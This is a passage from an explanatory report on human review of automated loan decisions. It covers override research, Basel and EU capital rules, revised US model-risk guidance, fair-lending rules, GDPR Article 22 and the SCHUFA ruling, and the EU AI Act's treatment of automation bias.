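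A flag can also harm the minority applicants it was meant to protect, if it leads reviewers to reject them more often than others. Sargeant and colleagues worry most about cases in which the model recommends approval, the flag marks the prediction as uncertain, and the reviewer rejects the applicant. The reviewer may know something relevant, or may be using the flag as an excuse for prejudice.

To support this warning, Sargeant and colleagues state that most lender overrides are no better than random or systematically favour already advantaged groups. They cite Angelova and colleagues, who studied bail judges, not lenders. In the study's 37,855 cases, judges overrode 12% of the algorithm's release recommendations and 54% of its detention recommendations. Nearly 70% of the judges did no better than random at predicting misconduct. That figure is a share of judges rather than of overrides,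 and it does not measure which groups they favoured.

In the original study, defendants whom judges detained against the algorithm's advice were more likely to be non-white than those whom judges released in line with it. But the detained defendants also had more previous arrests and convictions, so this raw comparison has the same problem as the 12% and 8% override rates. A survey of the judges is more suggestive. Judges who did worse than the algorithm reported giving far more importance to demographic factors such as race, while those who did better reported giving more to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources. However, Angelova and colleagues found that judges' overrides reduced accuracy by similar amounts for defendants of different races.

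The 10% of judges who beat the algorithm did so on fairness as well as accuracy, so predicting better did not require treating people less equally. These judges were hard to identify from their backgrounds because they resembled the others in age, politics and experience, though far fewer had worked in law enforcement. A lender that sends uncertain cases to people would similarly need to learn from results which reviewers handle them well.

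Sargeant and colleagues call for research on whether uncertainty flags change override rates more for some groups than for others. A lender could test this by showing the flag on a random half of its uncertain applications and comparing the override rates for each group within narrow score bands. It should count high-side and low-side overrides separately, because extra approvals for some members of a group could otherwise hide extra rejections of others.

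## What do laws and bank supervisors require of human review?

Few laws require a person to review every loan decision. International capital standards require human judgement and a record of overrides, but only from banks that use their own models to calculate their capital requirements. European Union law lets many rejected applicants ask a person to reconsider. American federal law requires lenders to give reasons for a rejection but allows a computer to make the decision.

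### Capital rules that count overrides

Banks must fund part of their lending with capital, mainly shareholders' money, so that they can absorb losses. Under the internal ratings-based (IRB) approach, a supervisor may let a bank use its own PDs to calculate how much capital it needs. An override that makes a borrower look safer can therefore lower the bank's capital requirement, which gives supervisors a reason to care who made it.

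The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *IRB approach*, in force since January 2023, sets out the conditions. The Committee brings together supervisors from the main financial centres, and its standards bind banks only once a country adopts them into law.

The standard allows banks to base ratings mainly on scoring models, but states that these models generally use only part of the available information. Banks must therefore use enough human judgement to consider relevant facts outside the model, and must have written guidance on how to combine this judgement with the model's results. They also need procedures for people to review the model's ratings, focusing on its known weaknesses.

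The rule on overrides covers more than most lenders' definitions do. Banks must monitor cases in which staff overrode a model's rating, excluded a variable or altered an input. They must name the people who can approve such changes and separately track how the overridden ratings perform. A bank would struggle to comply if it kept only the last scoring attempt, as the official systems did at the European lender that Berg and colleagues studied. For business loans, someone who doesn't directly benefit from the lending must complete or approve the rating.

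The EU applies these standards through its Capital Requirements Regulation, which binds banks directly. Article 174 repeats the duty to add human judgement to statistical models. Article 172 goes further than Basel on overrides by also requiring banks to analyse how each responsible person's overrides perform.

That analysis will often be inconclusive, because few reviewers make enough overrides to rule out chance. It also covers only borrowers, not the applicants whom reviewers turned down.

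### What replaced the 2011 guidance in the United States

From 2011, the main American guidance on models was SR 11-7, a letter that the Federal Reserve issued jointly with the OCC. It told banks to analyse overrides as part of monitoring a model, evaluate the reasons for them and track how they performed. Banks were to treat a high override rate, or overrides that consistently improved on the model, as a sign that the model might need rebuilding.

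The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued with the OCC and FDIC on April 17, replaced that letter. Its passage on monitoring no longer mentions overrides. It recommends comparing expert judgement with outcomes, but this covers only judgement used in designing a model, not reviewers' decisions about individual loans.

The new guidance keeps "effective challenge", which means critical analysis of a model by independent experts with enough standing to get it changed. This is also human review, but a bank could do it well while its loan officers approved whatever the model recommended.

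The agencies state that the guidance is not enforceable and that they won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act if poor control of a model leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. They expect the guidance to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The guidance excludes fixed if-then rules, generative AI (systems that produce text) and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with some independence). The OCC announced that the agencies would ask for public comments on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI.

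*Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article in American Banker, accepts that a framework built for statistical models was a poor fit for large language models, but objects to removing it without a replacement. It also notes that Congress's auditors had concluded that SR 11-7, though issued as guidance, was in effect a rule.

American examiners can still ask about overrides. The documents the OCC withdrew in April did not include its handbooks on retail and credit card lending. In June, *Bank regulators ramp up AI scrutiny in lending and underwriting* (Sexton, 2026) relayed a Reuters report that OCC and Federal Reserve examiners were routinely asking banks how they used AI in lending and what human oversight they had.

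A later change may weaken those questions. On August 27, the two agencies told examiners to focus on material financial risks, as Sanneh (2026) reported in *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures*. According to Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks*, this means less attention to process and documentation. An examiner will presumably find it harder to criticise a bank for a missing override log than for overrides that lose money. But without the log, neither the examiner nor the bank can easily tell which overrides lose money.

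### The OCC's framework for AI

The OCC's November 4 bulletin, *Super Intelligence* (2026), announced a framework to help examiners evaluate banks' use of AI. The current administration uses "super intelligence" to mean all AI, including simple systems.

The OCC's (2026) framework covers credit decisions but applies mainly to generative and agentic systems. Ordinary scoring models remain under the April guidance. Both documents therefore contain little about reviewers who accept or override a scorecard's recommendation.

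Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes two kinds of human control. A human in the loop reviews and approves an output before the bank uses it, such as an analyst who must approve each loan an AI agent proposes. A human on the loop monitors the system and has the authority and practical ability to intervene, such as a manager who watches the agent's approval rate and can switch it off.

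The appropriate amount of human involvement depends on how much harm is possible, how independently the system acts, how many decisions are involved and whether the bank can undo them. The OCC advises against judging risk by technical sophistication alone. A simple program that can move money may be more dangerous than an advanced one that only helps staff write drafts.

According to Morrison Foerster, the framework sets no requirements or supervisory expectations for banks. Critics object to this, among other things. Better Markets, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, complained that the framework ignores the risk that AI will reject creditworthy applicants without a clear reason (NJTODAY.NEWS, *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants*, 2026). It also objected that the OCC left out the principle that a bank's board and senior managers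 are ultimately responsible for its risks, and was inconsistent about whether AI is a separate category of risk.

The complaint about reasons is strongest as a criticism of enforcement, because lenders already have a legal duty to explain rejections and the framework doesn't relax it. In an August letter to Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee, Better Markets (2026) had asked for that duty to be enforced and for the model guidance to cover generative and agentic AI.

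Its other two complaints have some support in Morrison Foerster's summary. The framework discusses boards only as bodies that "may" set a risk appetite for AI and name accountable executives. It also tells examiners that banks need no separate risk appetite for AI, so a bank could reasonably wonder whether the OCC wants it to have one.

### How examiners compare overrides in fair-lending reviews

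The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans discrimination in lending on grounds such as race, sex and national origin. Examination procedures that American agencies issued jointly in 2009 treat unclear instructions about credit-score overrides as a warning sign and describe how to compare individual files.

Suppose a lender with a cut-off score of 640 approves a White applicant who scored 618 because she has had the same job for 12 years, but rejects a Black applicant who scored 625 and has been in his job just as long. The examiner would ask why the reason for the low-side override didn't apply to him too. For high-side overrides, the examiner checks whether the reason for rejecting a minority applicant also applied to White applicants whom the lender approved with equal or lower scores.

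This comparison uses scores and stated reasons, so it is more informative than a difference between two groups' override rates. However, it depends on honest and specific records. If the reviewer wrote only "strong application" in the first file, the examiner can't check whether the same reason applied to the second.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) writes Regulation B, which puts the Equal Credit Opportunity Act into practice. The regulation had referred to an "effects test" since 1977, according to *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, a critique by the National Consumer Law Center. Under that test, a neutral rule could be unlawful if it disproportionately harmed a protected group without sufficient justification. This is known as disparate impact, while disparate treatment means treating people differently because of their group.

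Effective July 21, the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) changed the regulation to expressly rule out liability for disparate impact under the Act, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). The CFPB had already stopped using disparate impact in its supervision and was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination.

Disparate impact still applies to lenders under the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages, and under many state laws, according to Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* (2026). Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) adds that courts may not accept the CFPB's reading of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA).

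National Mortgage Professional's *CFPB Final Rule Reshapes Fair Lending Enforcement Under ECOA* (2026) concludes that legal risk has shifted from statistical outcomes towards how lenders make and document their decisions. If so, overrides now carry more legal risk than the model. Suppose a scorecard gives immigrants low scores because their local credit histories are short. On the CFPB's reading, the unequal result does not by itself breach the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), but a reviewer breaches it by accepting long service with an employer as a reason to override the score only for native-born applicants.

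Better records and comparisons of decisions within score bands would reduce the risk of unequal exceptions while still allowing exceptions that help creditworthy immigrants. A cautious lender might ban overrides instead, which would remove the risk but also prevent those helpful exceptions.

### Whose reasons does a rejected applicant get?

The 2026 rule did not change lenders' duty to tell rejected applicants the specific main reasons for the rejection, or that they can ask for those reasons. The official commentary on Regulation B explains how this duty applies when both a score and a person contributed to the decision.

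If the score alone led to the rejection, the reasons the lender gives must be factors that the model scored. If the applicant passed scoring and a reviewer then rejected the application, the reasons must come from the reviewer's assessment. If the score fell in a grey band and a reviewer then rejected the application, the lender must give reasons from both the scored factors and the reviewer's assessment.

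To follow these rules, a lender has to know whether each rejection was a high-side override, which most override logs already record. A reviewer who rejects a high-scoring applicant also needs a specific reason to put in the letter, so a vague "gut feeling" is hard to defend. But no federal law entitles the applicant to have a person reconsider the decision.

### Europe's right to reach a person

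Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

A lender may still automate the decision if this is necessary for a contract with the applicant, if the applicant explicitly consents, or if national or EU law allows it with suitable safeguards. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the applicant obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed making the contract exception available even when a person could have made the decision.

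Under guidelines from European data protection authorities, a lender can't avoid Article 22 of the GDPR just by having an employee confirm each result. The employee must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. A reviewer who approves every recommendation without opening a file doesn't meet this standard.

The Court of Justice of the European Union widened Article 22's reach on December 7, 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit bureau. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her SCHUFA score. When she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, it cited trade secrecy and gave her only a general explanation. SCHUFA argued that it supplied a probability and that the bank made the decision.

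The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led to refusal. The Court reasoned that applicants would lose protection if only the bank's final step counted, because the bureau could say it made no decision and the bank could not explain a score it hadn't calculated.

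Another European law, the revised Consumer Credit Directive, gives applicants a right to human intervention regardless of how strongly the lender relies on the score. Member states had to apply it from November 20, 2026, and it covers most consumer loans of up to €100,000 other than mortgages. Applicants have the right whenever the lender uses automated processing of personal data to assess their creditworthiness, even if a person makes the final decision. They can ask for a clear explanation, give their point of view and request a review. In the German traffic-light system, both applicants with a yellow light and those with a red light would therefore have this right.

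### Showing that a lender doesn't draw strongly on a score

The SCHUFA ruling set no override rate below which a lender counts as drawing strongly on a score. The lender with 10,000 applications rejects 90% of those its model would reject, but its reviewers might have rejected nearly all these applicants without seeing the model's recommendation, so the 90% figure doesn't prove strong reliance. A high override rate doesn't prove independence either, because most of the overrides could follow from a blanket rule, such as approving anyone who already has a mortgage with the bank.

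The lender could test what its reviewers would decide without the bureau's score by hiding the score for a random half of the applicants with poor scores, much as the Dane County trial did with judges. Suppose reviewers who see the score reject 90% of these applicants. If those who don't see it reject 87%, the score is changing few decisions. If they reject 50%, the score adds about 40 percentage points to the rejection rate, and the lender would find it hard to deny that it draws strongly on the score.

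A lender that doesn't want to make real decisions without the score could have reviewers record a provisional decision before they see it. Individual files would also be useful evidence, especially those in which a reviewer learned something new, explained why it outweighed the score and had the authority to approve the loan. A court might give these files more weight than a statistical test, since it will usually be deciding about one applicant.

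Many lenders would not want to pass this test, since they buy bureau scores to use them. A lender that finds the score useful may do better to accept that Article 22 could apply and make sure applicants can reach someone who can help them.

The bureau's score may also be only one input to the lender's own model. The score might then have little influence, even though the lender's model decides nearly every case. If that model issues final rejections with no human involvement, the lender is itself making automated decisions, whatever the test shows about the bureau.

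### The AI Act's answer to automation bias

The EU's AI Act classifies systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those used to detect financial fraud. The category covers only individuals, so it doesn't include models that rate companies.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the developer to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, and disregard or override that output. The design must also help them stay aware that they may rely too much on the system, a tendency the article calls automation bias. Under Article 26, the lender using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

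Lenders do not have to meet these requirements for creditworthiness systems until December 2, 2027. The original date was August 2, 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 27, postponed it.

Some lenders may remain outside the Act even then. Its definition of AI is not meant to cover systems based solely on rules that people wrote, and HIIG found that German consumer lending relies mostly on fixed if-then rules. An applicant rejected by such a system would still have rights under the GDPR and the Consumer Credit Directive.

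Reviewers can also know about a bias and still not overcome it. The professionals in Gaudeul and colleagues' experiment received a warning that the AI might lead them to discriminate, but it had little apparent effect. A lender could train every reviewer about automation bias and still not know whether they catch mistakes. Testing them with planted errors would give it better evidence of whether its oversight works, although the Act doesn't specifically require this.

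### Is human review a real safeguard?

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), by Ben Green, makes the best-known case against relying on human review. Green, who also studied simulated loan decisions with Yiling Chen, examined 41 policies and found that they generally assumed people could catch an algorithm's mistakes, though research suggested that people often could not. They struggled to judge a prediction's accuracy, followed bad advice and overrode good advice, sometimes in ways that increased racial disparities.

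Green's more serious charge is that these policies can make matters worse. By promising that a person will check the results, an agency can justify using an algorithm that it otherwise could not defend. If something then goes wrong, the front-line reviewer gets the blame instead of those who chose the algorithm. Green proposed reversing the burden of proof, so that an agency would have to show that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision and that people can oversee it as proposed. The public would be able to review that evidence before the agency goes ahead.

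Green wrote about governments, and requiring public approval would be odd for a private lender's scorecard. The demand for evidence is easier to apply to banks. A supervisor could ask a bank to show how many planted errors its reviewers catch, or whether their overrides make money, before accepting human review as a control.

The lending research gives a less pessimistic picture of what people can do than Green does. Evaluators at the Chinese microlending platform improved on the algorithm, but only under the right conditions, which supports Green's point that a lender can't assume its reviewers will help.

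Some supervisors have similar doubts. In May 2026, *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reported that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation among major economies, had suggested that keeping overall accountability matters more than having a human in the loop. Their view resembles Better Markets' objection that the OCC should have stressed the responsibility of boards.

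Holding senior leaders accountable addresses problems that no reviewer can fix, such as a badly chosen cut-off or a sales target that rewards bad loans. An executive who answers for the results has a reason to find out whether reviewers are catching errors, and can replace them with a better control if they aren't. But a board sees totals, so its members may be satisfied with a default rate of 4% and never hear about individual cases such as the nurse on parental leave.

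Human review is valuable to the nurse because it lets her tell someone that she returns to full pay in three months. A reviewer who hears an applicant's objection is less likely to become complacent than one who checks every recommendation, because the objection gives the reviewer a specific question to investigate and often a new document to read.

Reviewing only the rejected applicants who object is also cheaper. At $20 for a full check, the example lender would spend $80,000 reviewing all 4,000 applicants its model would reject. If 5% of them object, reviewing only those costs $4,000. But people who don't know their rights, or can't tell what the model got wrong, won't object, so a clear explanation of the rejection matters as much as the right to a review. Some of those who object will have forged documents or weak cases, so the reviewer shouldn't treat persistence as evidence of creditworthiness.

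This kind of review may be worthwhile even when it changes few decisions. A refused loan can stop someone from buying a home or keeping a business open, and many people would think it wrong if nobody at the bank had to listen to the applicant or justify the refusal. Even when a model's output lists the main factors behind a refusal, only a person can take responsibility for using them.

That argument fails if the person has no power. An employee who can only read out the model's reasons gives the applicant someone to complain to, but no real chance of a different decision. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for the position of people who take the blame for an automated system they barely control. To avoid putting its staff in that position, a lender has to give them the time to look into an objection, the authority to approve the loan, and protection from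 blame if a reasonable override later ends in default.
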